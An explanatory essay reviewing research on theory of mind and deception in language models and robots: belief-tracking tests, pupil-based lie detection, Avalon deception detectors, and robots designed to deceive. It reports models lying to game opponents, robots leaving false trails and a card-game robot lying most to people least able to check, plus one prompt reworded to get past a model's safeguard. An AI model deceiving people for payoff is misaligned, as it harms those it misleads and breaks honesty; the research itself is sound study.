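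| Teammate or opponent | Varies | Acting would mean relying on an opponent or helping one (lying to an opponent can also count as correct) | The teammate has or needs the information |

In each task, a model that always made the same choice would score 50%. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, from seven providers, on 26 scenarios. Each model saw every scenario ten times, with different objects and containers, and ten people saw each scenario once. To check that the game was unfamiliar, Ackerman searched four public training datasets for twelve distinctive phrases from it and found most were rare or absent.

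Without written reasoning, the most recent models matched or exceeded people at modelling other players. No model did notably better than chance on the self-knowledge tasks, and newer models did no better on them than older ones. People did about equally well on all the tasks.

Success at modelling others was uneven, though. Ackerman chose seven models with at least partial success for follow-up experiments. Without written reasoning, they averaged 89.3% on tracking the teammate's knowledge but 64.3% on telling true beliefs from false ones. One model scored 98.3% on the second task, and the other six scored between 53.3% and 63.3%. Their typical error was to tell a teammate something he already believed. In one scenario, B watches C put an orange in the bag and then leaves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. When it could reason in writing, it identified that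 B had seen the orange go in and chose to pass.

Ackerman also reports that without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 failed every task. That claim is too broad, because the seven follow-up models include GPT-4o, from 2024, and all seven scored at least 76.7% on the teammate's knowledge.

With written reasoning, even older models did well at modelling others. The best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks, and several recent ones matched people on self-knowledge. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, the player leaves, and the player is then told they will have to say what is in the box. GPT-5 passed when it had to act at once, but when it could reason first, it reasoned that the others, still inside, might have moved the apple, so it asked B.

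Reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek-R1 asked its teammate in one of three almost identical scenes of this kind. In the other two, it passed after reasoning that nothing had moved because the story mentioned no changes, even though the rules state that players don't hear about changes made while they are outside. Models did better when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" instead of "you", but very frequent use of "I" coincided with repeated claims to know the answer.

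Reasoning also made the models better at lying to opponents. In one case, C knew there was an apple in the bag, and GPT-5-Chat reasoned that telling C it was a brick might make the other team lose a point. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests this may be due to how the companies train the models' character.

### Did the models know that they didn't know?

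A model that passes in the self-knowledge task may still have recognized that it doesn't know where the object is. If it asks its teammate, it gains one point and loses half a point, for a net score of 0.5. If it passes and guesses that the object hasn't moved, its expected score equals the probability that the guess is right. Passing is therefore the better choice whenever the model estimates that probability at more than one half. The rules don't specify how often objects move, so passing can be a reasonable gamble.

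In one of Ackerman's controls, six of the follow-up models read the same scenarios but answered one-word questions instead of choosing an action. They correctly named the object the teammate believed was in the container in 99.7% of the false-belief cases. They were right 95.0% of the time about whether the teammate knew the contents for certain, but only 61.5% of the time about whether they themselves knew. No points depended on the answers, so the models had no reason to gamble, and they do seem to be poor at recognising their own ignorance when they can't reason in writing.

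With only six models, the true average could be from 49% to 74%, and individual models scored between 50% and 77.5%. The seven weakest models still available did better on this question than the capable ones, averaging 73.8%. If that difference is real, greater general capability alone doesn't make a model better at this.

In the other control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The follow-up models' average rose from 53.2% to 91.9% on self-knowledge, and from 64.3% to 97.4% on true and false beliefs. The models could evidently follow the rules of the game when they didn't have to work out the beliefs themselves. However, the list included a reminder to a player who had left that "things can happen while you are out of the room". This comes close to advising the player to ask, and may explain part of the improvement on self-knowledge. One model,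 DeepSeek V3.1, did worse on self-knowledge with the list.

Ackerman also lengthened the scenarios by adding either irrelevant events or changes to what people knew or believed, for example by moving an object away and back again while the teammate was out. For models that weren't reasoning in writing, the irrelevant events had little consistent effect, but the changes in knowledge or belief lowered scores on tasks about other players. We would expect this if the models were tracking beliefs, although a relevant extra move could also make a learned pattern harder to match.

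The comparison with people is rough, because Ackerman recruited the ten participants through online groups for AI alignment research and suspects that they were more intelligent and attentive than most people. Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the tasks are clear and possible. All the results also come from one game about knowledge and belief, which doesn't test whether models know their own desires or intentions. The newest models tested were from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better without written reasoning.

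A robot that doesn't recognize when its own information may be out of date is likely to suspect honest people. Suppose it sees a tablet on a resident's tray, and a nurse removes the tablet while the robot is away recharging. When the robot returns, the resident says that there was no tablet for her. If the robot treats what it last saw as current, her statement contradicts its beliefs, and it may start looking for her motive to lie. The robot could make this mistake even if it correctly tracked everything she believes.

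### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

Models can also have trouble with a belief that a user states outright. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested how well 15 models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. The models correctly answered 80.7% of questions about somebody else's belief, but only 54.4% of those about the speaker's own.

Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), an interview with researcher James Zou, describes a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10%, but the model responds that the 10% figure is a myth.

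The group later tested 24 models on 13,000 questions in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on users' true beliefs to 64.4% on their false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's 2025 press release of the same title, models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user said "I believe". For a third person's beliefs, such as "Mary believes", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

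The small drop for Mary suggests that the newer models can represent a false belief. Their difficulty with "I believe" more likely comes from a tendency to correct users, since "Mary believes" attributes the same belief to someone else. If so, a designer might avoid the problem by rewriting the user's words before passing them to the model, so that "I believe I'm allergic to Tylenol" becomes "the patient believes he is allergic to Tylenol".

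This error is serious for the emergency physician. A model that replies only with the facts hasn't recorded what the patient believes, so it can't distinguish a mistaken patient from a lying one. Zou said that even models designed for reasoning had difficulty separating beliefs from facts. But the tests ended in 2025, and the "newer" models start with GPT-4o, so the averages may not hold for models released in 2026.

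### Signals inside the model

A model that can track beliefs without writing anything down should show some sign of it in its internal activity. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this sign using linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activity. The probes could detect both what a story's main character believed and what was actually true in the story.

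In one of their stories, a potter named Fatima leaves her kiln off overnight to cool. A power surge turns it on, and she doesn't feel the heat. When asked what Fatima believes, the model wrongly answered that she thinks the kiln is hot. After the researchers altered its internal activity, it correctly answered that she thinks the kiln is off and cool. This is better evidence than a successful probe alone because it suggests that the model's answers depend on the signal. But the signal might partly respond to phrases such as "does not feel" or "does not notice", which appear in many of these stories and reveal that the character has missed something.

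The "self" in Zhu and colleagues' title is different from the one in Ackerman's game. For them, the model's own belief is what it has read about the true state of the story, and it has read the whole story. The story about Fatima's kiln tests whether a model can keep her view apart from the facts, but not whether it can notice that nobody has told it something, which the models in Ackerman's game failed to do.

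Robots with cameras would need to track beliefs from more than text. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used similar probes on LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as input, and found many components whose activity encoded what a character in the scene believed. Both experiments used models that are now old. Probing also requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies usually don't give outsiders if they offer the model only as an online service.

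### Partners who know less, and beliefs that change

In Ackerman's game, a model can work out who knows what by noting who was in the room. The task in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) also requires the model to predict how another player will use what he knows. Two players each have a profession, see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "galley" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "galley" is the natural choice because it suggests both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, she should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, both should choose "time", which is unrelated to either profession.

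Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them small. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others did so in only about 20–30% of the games in which one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. Most failures in that condition occurred because at least one player chose a word that suited its own profession, which its partner had no way to know.

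These results need some caution. Rocca and colleagues work at Google and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the scenarios and judge the models' reasoning, though not to decide whether two players had chosen the same word. They tested no model of comparable strength from another company. The right answer in the third condition is also debatable, because a baker who sees "anchor" on the list might guess that it belongs to her partner's profession and choose it.

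Beliefs also change during a conversation, and a robot that suspects a lie has to remember the earlier ones. If a patient says on Monday that he has never taken Vicodin and learns on Tuesday that his previous doctor prescribed it, his Monday statement was a mistake. To recognize this, the robot has to recall what he believed on Monday.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six language models on artificial conversations in which a speaker changes his mind at a planned moment. In one, a customer thinks that a restaurant accepts same-day bookings and then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. The models were right 63.9% of the time about what a speaker believed after the change, but only 27.7% of the time about what he had believed before it.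 On second-order questions, about what one speaker thought the other believed, they averaged 47.2%.

The models were small or old, and the best, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 40.9% on questions about earlier beliefs. Other language models generated the conversations and checked the questions, and Nguyen and colleagues had no human scores for comparison. The result is therefore weak evidence about current models, but a designer can easily avoid the problem by saving each belief with the time the robot recorded it.

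### From knowing to using

*TactfulToM* (2025) tested nine models from four families, some of which reason before answering, on conversations containing white lies. The models could track people's mental states but failed to use them to work out why someone had lied. In the case of Will's singing, such a model might report that Alistair thinks Will sings badly but misread why Alistair complimented him. Juneja and colleagues found a similar gap between tracking beliefs and using them on the harder tasks in their simulated houses.

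Models that reason look more capable in competitive games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to its estimate of what the employee expected. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people. GPT-4.1 did much worse, but it caught up when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how deeply it reasoned to suit its opponent and outperformed people.

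A player can score well in these games without modeling the opponent well. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to predict the employer's choice first, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than random guesses. Groups of players that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from switching more. GPT-5's ability to adapt to different opponents is stronger evidence of opponent modeling. OpenAI has released more capable models since the experiments ended in October 2025.

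### Would any of this work in a live conversation?

Language models are best at reporting another person's false belief after reading a short text that describes who saw what. Recent models do this almost perfectly, even without written reasoning. They depend much more on written reasoning to recognise their own ignorance and to notice that a person doesn't need to be told something.

A separate program in the robot could supply some of what the language model fails to work out by listing, before each reply, what each person has seen, when the robot was out of the room, and what might have changed since. A similar list of beliefs in Ackerman's study helped capable models a great deal. It gave no consistent improvement to six of the seven weakest models, even though most of them could answer simple questions about who believed what. Such a list may therefore help less with a model small enough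 to run on the robot's own computer.

These studies don't show whether a model can do the same in a live conversation with a person who may be lying to it. In Ackerman's game, a reliable narrator tells the model who left the room. A robot has to learn this from its cameras and from what people tell it, which may be false. It also has less time, because a visitor who asks a question won't wait long for the robot to write out several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers.

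Researchers could test this by moving the game into a real room. The robot would watch people hide objects, leave for a few minutes, and come back to find out what had happened. Some people would lie to it, some would tell it honestly about changes it had missed, and others would be sincerely mistaken. The researchers would measure how many lies the robot caught and how often it accused an honest person because it had forgotten that it had been away.

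## Can a machine detect deception without theory of mind?

A machine could pick out liars without modeling their intentions, as long as liars differ from honest people in some way it can measure. Bridewell and Isaac's requirement therefore splits into three claims: that a machine needs theory of mind to notice deception, to classify it, and to respond well to it. The emergency physician notices deception when she suspects the patient's story, classifies it when she decides that he is lying and hasn't confused two drug names, and responds when she offers him ibuprofen. Any of the three claims could be false while the others are true, and noticing is the easiest of the three tasks to do without theory of mind.

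### Lies in the eyes

Inventing a story usually takes more mental effort than remembering one, and effort tends to widen the pupils and delay the answer. In *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?*, Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues (2019) tested whether a robot could use these signs to detect lies. They showed 28 people videos of two robberies. Each participant had to answer truthfully about one robbery, as a witness who wanted the criminal caught, and lie about the other to protect a relative. The humanoid robot iCub and a human investigator each asked ten questions about each video, while eye-tracking glasses recorded the participant's pupils.

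Participants took longer to answer and had wider pupils when they lied, whichever investigator was asking. The researchers excluded two participants, trained a program on 80% of the rest and tested it on the others. They tuned the program to miss as few lies as possible. It caught 82 of 100 lies but also flagged 44 of 100 true answers, for an accuracy of 69%. Each participant gave about 40 answers, so the test covered only about five people. Accuracy fell to 63% on answers from a pilot study with different questions. It rose to 73% when the program had trained on other answers from the same people, as a care-home robot could with its residents.

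In *Your eyes never lie* (Pasquali, Rea and colleagues, 2020), iCub played a magician who had to say which card a player was describing falsely. A simple method based on pupil size picked the right card 71.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% by chance. This task is easier than a physician's because the robot knows that one description is false and only has to find the one that stands out. A physician doesn't know how many of her patient's statements are false, if any. *Magic iCub* (2021) describes the robot catching lies in a card game autonomously. In another version, players first lied about one card that the researchers had chosen, so that iCub could learn how their pupils reacted. They then decided freely whether to lie about each of six more cards, and the robot's average accuracy was 70.8%.

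Most people are worse at this. In an online survey, people watched 20 videos of speakers describing drawings to iCub and judged whether each description was true. They were right 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. They did better on the videos that the robot's pupil method got wrong, so they were probably using different information. Professionals may do better, since Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 65% for experienced ones such as police officers. Their own program did only slightly better, and it relied on answer times they measured by hand, because an automatic method mistook the sounds some people made before answering for the answer itself.

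### What wide pupils can mean

Pupils also widen for reasons unrelated to lying. *Truth and lies in your eyes* lists changes in light, interest, surprise, uncertainty, stress and pain. A patient who truthfully reports a terrible headache may therefore appear to be lying, because the pain widens his pupils.

Even when the cause is mental effort, that effort may not come from deception. In another iCub game, 39 people either described what was on a card or invented a description, and the robot detected the inventions from pupil size alone. The researchers designed this as a test of creativity, which they regard as one component of lying. The robot may have been detecting invention in the earlier games too.

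If so, it could miss a lie that the speaker doesn't have to make up on the spot. A patient who has told the same false story in four hospitals can repeat it easily, while an honest patient may struggle to remember which tablet gave him a rash ten years ago. The participants in the robbery experiment had to make up their lies soon after watching a video, which probably made the signs of effort stronger.

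Paltering is also hard to catch this way. The car salesman who praises the good wheels doesn't have to invent anything. He may think about what to mention, but so does an honest salesman who wants to be helpful.

### Checking the facts

A machine can avoid these problems by ignoring the speaker and checking the statement. Hospital records can cast doubt on the patient's claim that he has an allergy, even if he looks calm. But a fact-check can't show whether he was lying or mistaken, and it finds nothing false in what the salesman says about the wheels.

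The two methods could make up for each other's weaknesses. A mistaken person believes what he says, so he shouldn't need to invent anything. A machine could therefore label a false statement a lie if the speaker shows signs of effort, and a mistake if he doesn't. This is the best argument against requiring theory of mind, because the machine would distinguish lies from mistakes without a record of anyone's beliefs or goals.

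Current cues are too weak for this to work well. In the earlier illustration, the patient who contradicted himself about Vicodin had a 51% chance of lying. If the error rates of the program from the robbery experiment held in a hospital, that chance would rise to 66% if the program flagged his answer and fall to 25% if it didn't. In both cases, under the illustration's assumptions about how bad each outcome would be, the physician should check his story without accusing him.

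Consistency checks can also expose people who haven't said anything false. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far such checks go in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. The paper's version has three Good players and two Evil ones. In each round, a leader picks a team of two or three for a quest, and each member secretly plays a pass or a fail card. Good players always play a pass, and a single fail card makes the quest fail. The Evil players know everyone's role, while each Good player knows only their own. One Good player, the Investigator, has to identify both Evil players.

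In one game, the Investigator went on a quest with only player 4, and it failed. He had played a pass, so he knew player 4 was Evil. Players 2, 3 and 5 then failed a quest together, so one of them also had to be Evil, but he couldn't tell which from the results. He could deduce this without considering what anyone believed or wanted.

Across 250 games, the quest results identified both Evil players in only 12. Guessing among the remaining possibilities would identify both players in about 69 of the other 238. To do better, the Investigator has to learn something from how the players propose teams, vote and talk.

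### Robots that mislead without modeling anyone

Some deceptive behaviour comes from machines that have no model of other minds. Mitri, Floreano and Keller reported in 2009 that robots competing for food evolved to suppress light signals that revealed the food's location. In such experiments, researchers copy the control programs of the most successful robots with small random changes, and repeat this over many generations. Aitchison and colleagues mention a related experiment in which teams of robots evolved misleading signals that harmed their opponents and so reduced competition for food.

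This isn't deception by the definition we have used, because the robots don't intend anyone to believe anything. But their rivals lose food just as they would if they were deceived. A rival doesn't need theory of mind to protect itself either. It only has to stop relying on the light once the light no longer predicts food, and it could use source scores to do that.

A machine without theory of mind may be able to tell whether a robot is hiding food or has a broken lamp. A robot with a broken lamp is dark everywhere, but one that is hiding food goes dark only near the food. A rival that kept track of where lights went out could learn this pattern and use it to find the food, without thinking that the robot wants to keep the food for itself.

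This works because evolved robots change their habits slowly. A person who noticed that rivals were following the darkness could start switching off his light in empty places the same afternoon. Old patterns would then mislead the rivals, who would do better if they knew his goal. So a deceiver's ability to adapt may matter more to the listener than whether the deceiver has a theory of mind.

### Is it enough to track what people know?

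A machine could also keep a simpler record of other minds than Bridewell and Isaac proposed. Westra and Nagel argue in *Mindreading in Conversation* that most cooperative conversation requires people to track only what others know. A robot that worked this way would keep one picture of the world and note which parts of it each person knows. If Ben saw the key go into the box, the robot would record that he knows where it is, without storing a separate picture for him.

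Tracking what someone knows is still theory of mind, because knowledge is a mental state, but it is a less demanding kind. It explains a lot of ordinary talk. For example, when a doctor taking a medical history says "You're married", the patient takes it as a question, because both assume that he knows whether he is married and that the doctor may not. The doctor can keep track of the fact that he knows the answer without knowing it herself.

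A robot that represents a person's belief, by contrast, has to keep what the person believes separate from its own picture of the world. Westra and Nagel argue that this is difficult even when the belief is true. In one kind of experiment, a person watches an object go into a green box. While his back is turned, somebody takes it out and puts it back. He still believes it is in the green box, and he is right by luck. Five-year-olds seem to treat him as not knowing where the object is, and fail to predict that he will look in the right place.

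Westra and Nagel think that deception requires belief tracking, because a liar has to keep the false picture he wants his listener to accept separate from what he believes himself. They are more tentative about whether a listener needs belief tracking to suspect a lie, but they note that children start to be wary of deceivers at around four, about when they begin to pass the false-belief task. Adults describing a silent video also mention beliefs more often if it shows a deception that gives someone a false belief. These findings suggest that people think about beliefs when they recognise deception, but don't prove that they have to.

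A robot could catch some lies by tracking knowledge alone. In the table's example, the key is in the box and four people talk to Anna about it.

| Speaker | Remark | What a fact-check finds | What knowledge tracking adds | What belief and goal tracking adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben saw the key go into the box and wants Anna to look elsewhere | "It's in the drawer" | False | He knows where it is | He wants her to believe it is in the drawer |
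| Carl last saw it in the drawer | "It's in the drawer" | False | He doesn't know where it is | He believes what he says |
| Dora has no idea but wants to seem helpful | "It's in the drawer" | False | She doesn't know where it is | She has no belief either way |
| Ed saw it go into the box and wants Anna to look elsewhere | "You left it in the drawer" | True | He knows where it is | He wants her to believe it is still there |

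Knowledge tracking separates Ben's lie from Carl's mistake, though it can't rule out that Ben misspoke. It can't separate Carl's mistake from Dora's bullshit, because neither of them knows where the key is. It also misses Ed's paltering, since he knows the facts and says something true. It would also miss Maxi's attempt to deceive his rival when he accidentally tells the truth. Maxi doesn't know where his chocolate is, so only his false belief shows that he meant to mislead.

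One problem with default ascription is that it can make a patient seem not to know whether his own head hurts. A program that tracks who knows the answer to a question would avoid this by recording that the patient knows, because people normally know such things about themselves. If his report of a headache later turned out to be false, the physician could rule out an honest mistake.

In these examples, a robot needs some theory of mind to classify deception, but for a plain lie about something it can check, it needs less than Bridewell and Isaac proposed. A robot might someday use cues to tell all four speakers apart without representing their minds, but the pupil experiments only separated lies from true answers.

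### Training a detector on nested beliefs

If belief tracking helps a machine detect deception, adding it should improve performance. Two projects have tried adding it to language models that play Avalon. The first, Wang and colleagues' ReCon ("recursive contemplation", 2023–2024), has a model reason in two passes before it speaks. In the first pass, the model considers the game from each player's point of view and judges that player's likely role. In the second, it reconsiders its conclusions and planned statement from the other players' perspectives.

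According to Saad and colleagues, ReCon raised models' win rates. That alone doesn't show that perspective-taking was responsible, because a model may also play better when it has a second chance to find its mistakes. A fair comparison would give another model two passes with no mention of anyone's perspective.

Saad and colleagues argue that a detector has to represent both what a suspect believes and what he wants others to believe. To train one, they had language models write the dialogue for 250 games. GPT-5.4 then wrote the Investigator's reasoning after every round. For each player, this reasoning includes an innocent and a guilty explanation of their behaviour, a level of suspicion and a first-order belief. It adds a second-order belief only for players under strong suspicion. In one game, a suspect deflects an accusation after a failed quest, and the Investigator infers that he expects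 the confusion to delay a verdict against him.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. A game counted as solved if the model's last verdict listed both Evil players and nobody else. Picking two players at random would solve about four of the 25 test games.

| Model | Games solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
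| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, alternative prompt | 6 |

It is impressive that such a small model matched Claude Opus 5.5, but with only 25 games, a lead of two over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. Saad and colleagues trained the best version only once. A similar version, trained three times, solved 16 games on average. Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue 16 of the games because Anthropic's system flagged the request for a "reasoning trace" as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, so Saad and colleagues had to reword its prompt.

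The results were weaker on 20 games that people had played. These games had six players and extra roles, so the rules were also unfamiliar to the detector. The best version solved 7 games. Without training, the same model solved 4 with the same prompt and 8 with the alternative one.

The trained versions did do better in individual rounds. Saad and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the Evil players and accuses fewer of the others. The untrained models scored 0.43 and 0.46, and the trained versions 0.53 to 0.60. But a detector that accused all five other players in every round would score 0.57. Much of the improvement came from naming more suspects, since the untrained models often named one player or nobody. The best version was still somewhat selective, since 53% of the players it named were Evil, compared with 40% for a detector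 that named them all.

### Did the nested beliefs help?

We can't credit these gains to the nested beliefs, because Saad and colleagues never trained a version without them. Every version learned from the same kind of reasoning, which included explanations, suspicion levels, beliefs and verdicts. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

The training method gave the model little incentive to state accurate beliefs. The second stage rewarded it for good answers and for stating a belief for every player, and penalized it for adding second-order beliefs about players it didn't strongly suspect, but didn't check whether the beliefs were correct.

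The points for correct roles seem to have mattered more than the reward for stating beliefs. In the first set of rewards, the model could get full marks on two of them without identifying the Evil players. Saad and colleagues replaced these two with rewards for judging roles correctly and for suspecting Evil players more than Good ones, and left the reward for stating beliefs unchanged. In the version that learned only the Investigator's reasoning, the share of games solved rose from an average of 33% to 64%.

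The model may also have learned to recognise styles of speech. Each remark in the training games follows one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or gaslighting. Most tactics are available only to Good players or only to Evil players, and about 86% of the remarks use one of these. A model that recognises the tactic from the wording can therefore often identify the side without tracking anyone's beliefs. The best version was also trained to name the tactics. People don't choose their words from such a list, which may be one reason the detector did worse on their games.

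GPT-5.4's original reasoning named the right pair in 233 of the 250 games, but this isn't clear evidence for belief tracking either. For each round, GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of its reasoning, one using ReCon and one using a method without ReCon's perspective steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could see the players' true roles, chose between them. When both versions met its criteria, it favoured the one closer to those roles. It chose the ReCon version 64% of the time overall. This is the closest thing to a comparison of reasoning with and without perspective-taking, but both versions had to include nested beliefs, and Claude's choices don't show how many games each method would have solved alone.

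A better test would be to delete the beliefs from the training examples, keep everything else, and train the model again. Researchers could also train a second version with beliefs from a different game, so that the text was just as long but the beliefs didn't fit the players. If the original outperformed both versions over several runs, the content of the beliefs would probably be helping. These tests would take little computing by the standards of AI research, since each full training run took at most about 35 hours on one processor.

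### Responding to someone who adapts

Even a successful test of this kind would show only that nested beliefs help a machine identify deceivers, not that they help it respond to them. The Investigator speaks after each quest, but Saad and colleagues fixed the teams, votes and results before generating any dialogue, so its comments cannot change them. ReCon's win rates are more relevant to responding, because a player in a live game has to persuade others and choose whom to trust.

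A machine can respond well without theory of mind if its designer has already found an action that is safe whatever the speaker is thinking. The care-home robot, for example, can withhold a second painkiller until a nurse has checked, because its designer considered in advance what residents might be thinking.

Such a rule may stop working when someone learns to get around it. Suppose a resident learns that the robot replaces any tablet that falls on the floor, so she starts dropping tablets and hiding them. A rule about second doses may not cover this. A robot that records that she wants more medicine than her doctor prescribed has a reason to check the floor before replacing a tablet. It can work out that it should check the first time she tries this, whereas a robot that learns only from past outcomes may have to be fooled several times.

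Researchers could test whether belief tracking helps mainly with responding to deception rather than detecting it. The same people would play repeated games against two versions of a detector, one that tracks nested beliefs and one that doesn't. If belief tracking helps mainly with responding, the two versions should do about equally well at first. The version that tracks beliefs should then do better as the players learn how each version reacts and change their lies.

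## Does the ability to detect lies bring the ability to tell them?

A machine that can store the entry needed to detect a lie can also store the entry needed to tell one. The emergency physician suspects a lie when she records that her patient wants her to believe he has a headache. To lie to him, she would need the same kind of entry with the roles exchanged. In FIDE's notation, Jones recognises Pratt's lie with (B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(P)))). To deceive Pratt about some other matter Q, Jones needs only (G Jones (B Pratt Q)).

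But to tell a lie, Jones needs more than the ability to represent one. He needs a goal that a lie would serve, such as keeping Pratt from applying for a job that Jones wants. He needs a plan, so he has to predict what Pratt will believe after each thing he might say. And he has to rank his goal above T, the norm of saying only what one believes. A robot that can predict how a patient will react to an offer of ibuprofen already has much of the planning ability, but detecting lies doesn't give it the goal or make it rank that goal above T.

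In a 2017 Gizmodo interview, Bridewell listed the same three capacities for recognising deception and for engaging in it: theory of mind and ways to represent ulterior motives and standing norms. A robot that detects deception represents another agent's motives and norms, whereas one that deceives acts on its own. A robot can therefore record that a patient ranks intoxication above honesty without itself ranking anything above honesty. The three-year-olds who began to deceive an experimenter after learning about mental states already had a motive, because they wanted the stickers.

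### A robot that leaves a false trail

A robot can also deceive without being able to detect deception. In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), Wagner and Arkin describe a robot that has to hide from soldiers overrunning a military base. They define deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, so even a grasshopper that looks like moss is a deceiver. This definition is broader than ours because it doesn't require intent.

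Their first program decides when to deceive. It lists the payoffs to the robot and the other party for each combination of their actions, and recommends deception if the robot's payoff depends heavily on what the other party does and their interests conflict. Poker players meet both conditions, but teammates don't because their interests don't conflict.

In a simulation with 1,000 random sets of payoffs, 19.1% met the conditions for deception. A robot that deceived in those cases got significantly higher payoffs than one that never did, even when the deception worked only 80% of the time. This result was nearly guaranteed by the assumption that a deceived opponent would act on the false payoffs. The program also treats deception as warranted whenever it increases the deceiver's payoff. A physician whose patient is trying to get narcotics has a conflict with someone whose actions affect her,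 so such a program might advise her to deceive him in return.

The second program chooses how to deceive. Suppose the robot is hiding in the left of three corridors. It first works out a false set of payoffs for the seeker to believe, in which searching the left corridor looks worse than it is and searching the others looks better. Then it predicts how each false signal it could leave would change the seeker's beliefs, and picks the one that would bring them closest to those payoffs. In one of Wagner and Arkin's calculations, heat, sounds and tracks all point to the right corridor, and the robot predicts that the seeker will give that corridor a probability of 0.93 and each of the others about 0.03.

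To make these predictions, the robot needs a partner model, which contains the features it uses to recognise the other party, the actions that party can take, and their payoffs. Wagner and Arkin tested whether a better model makes deception more successful. Their simulation had eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including one with no sensors. Before hiding, the robot could ask the seeker up to three questions about its sensors, and the seeker answered honestly.

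The seeker searched the wrong corridor 78% of the time when the hider asked nothing and 95% of the time when it asked all three questions. A seeker that guessed would be wrong 67% of the time. The 95% is about the highest rate possible, because if one seeker in eight has no sensors and must guess, while all the others follow the false trail, the hider escapes in 96% of games.

Knowing more about the seeker helped the hider, but the hider learned which signals the seeker could perceive. It didn't need to know whether the seeker suspected a trick, because no seeker ever did. This is first-order modeling of an opponent that believes every signal, much as Briggs's gullible robot believed everything its operator told it.

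Wagner and Arkin then used real robots, small wheeled machines called Rovios. Colored markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and a robot usually knocked some over on its way. The hiding robot went to each place ten times to learn which markers tended to fall. In the test, it knocked over the markers for one place and then went to hide in another.

The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. That is weak evidence that the deception worked, because a seeker that guessed would do at least as badly about 30% of the time. But in seven of the trials, the hider failed to knock over the markers it meant to, and these included all five trials in which the seeker chose correctly. In the 13 trials where the hider carried out the deception as planned, the seeker was wrong every time, which would happen by luck only about 0.5% of the time.

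The hider also relied on something like default ascription. It had learned from its own trips what each pattern of fallen markers meant, and it chose its signals as if the seeker would read them the same way. The seeker had learned somewhat different probabilities from separate trips. The hider's assumption worked because their experience was similar enough, but it might fail with a human seeker, who could notice that the tracks turn off after the last marker.

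### A robot that lies about cards

In *Lies and Deception* (2016), Wagner extended this approach to speech. A humanoid NAO robot looked at a playing card, a person guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot said whether the guess was right but didn't show the card. In one version of the game, both gained if the person thought he had guessed correctly. In another, the robot gained only if he thought he was wrong.

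Wagner made the robot either egoistic, maximising its own points, or altruistic, maximising the person's. In the competitive game, the egoistic robot lied every time the guess was right and never when it was wrong. The altruistic robot did the reverse, telling people who had guessed wrong that they were right. When both parties gained from a correct guess, both robots told this lie.

Wagner points out that the robot had no concept of a lie. It could make either announcement and picked the one with the better payoff. This shows that a program can produce both selfish and kind lies from payoffs alone, but not that the robot could fool anyone, because a coin flip determined each guess.

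In a harder game, the person could challenge the robot's announcement, and the robot lost 20 points if he challenged a lie. The person always guessed correctly. He challenged 80% of the time when he wore an orange uniform and 20% of the time when he wore a green one. Wagner compared three versions of the robot over 24 rounds.

| What the robot learned | Lies to frequent challengers | Lies to rare challengers | Robot's score |
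|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | −240 |
| Each person's habits | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Each person's habits, and what the uniform predicts | 25% | 92% | −160 |

With 12 rounds for each uniform, the drop from 50% to 25% is only three lies. A drop makes sense, though, because a robot has less reason to lie to someone if it can tell from his uniform that he will challenge it.

The result is also troubling because the robot became more honest only with people who were likely to catch it. In a care home, it would lie most to the residents who were least able to check what it said. As it learned more about people, it became more selective about whom it lied to, because it had no norm of truthfulness that could outweigh the points.

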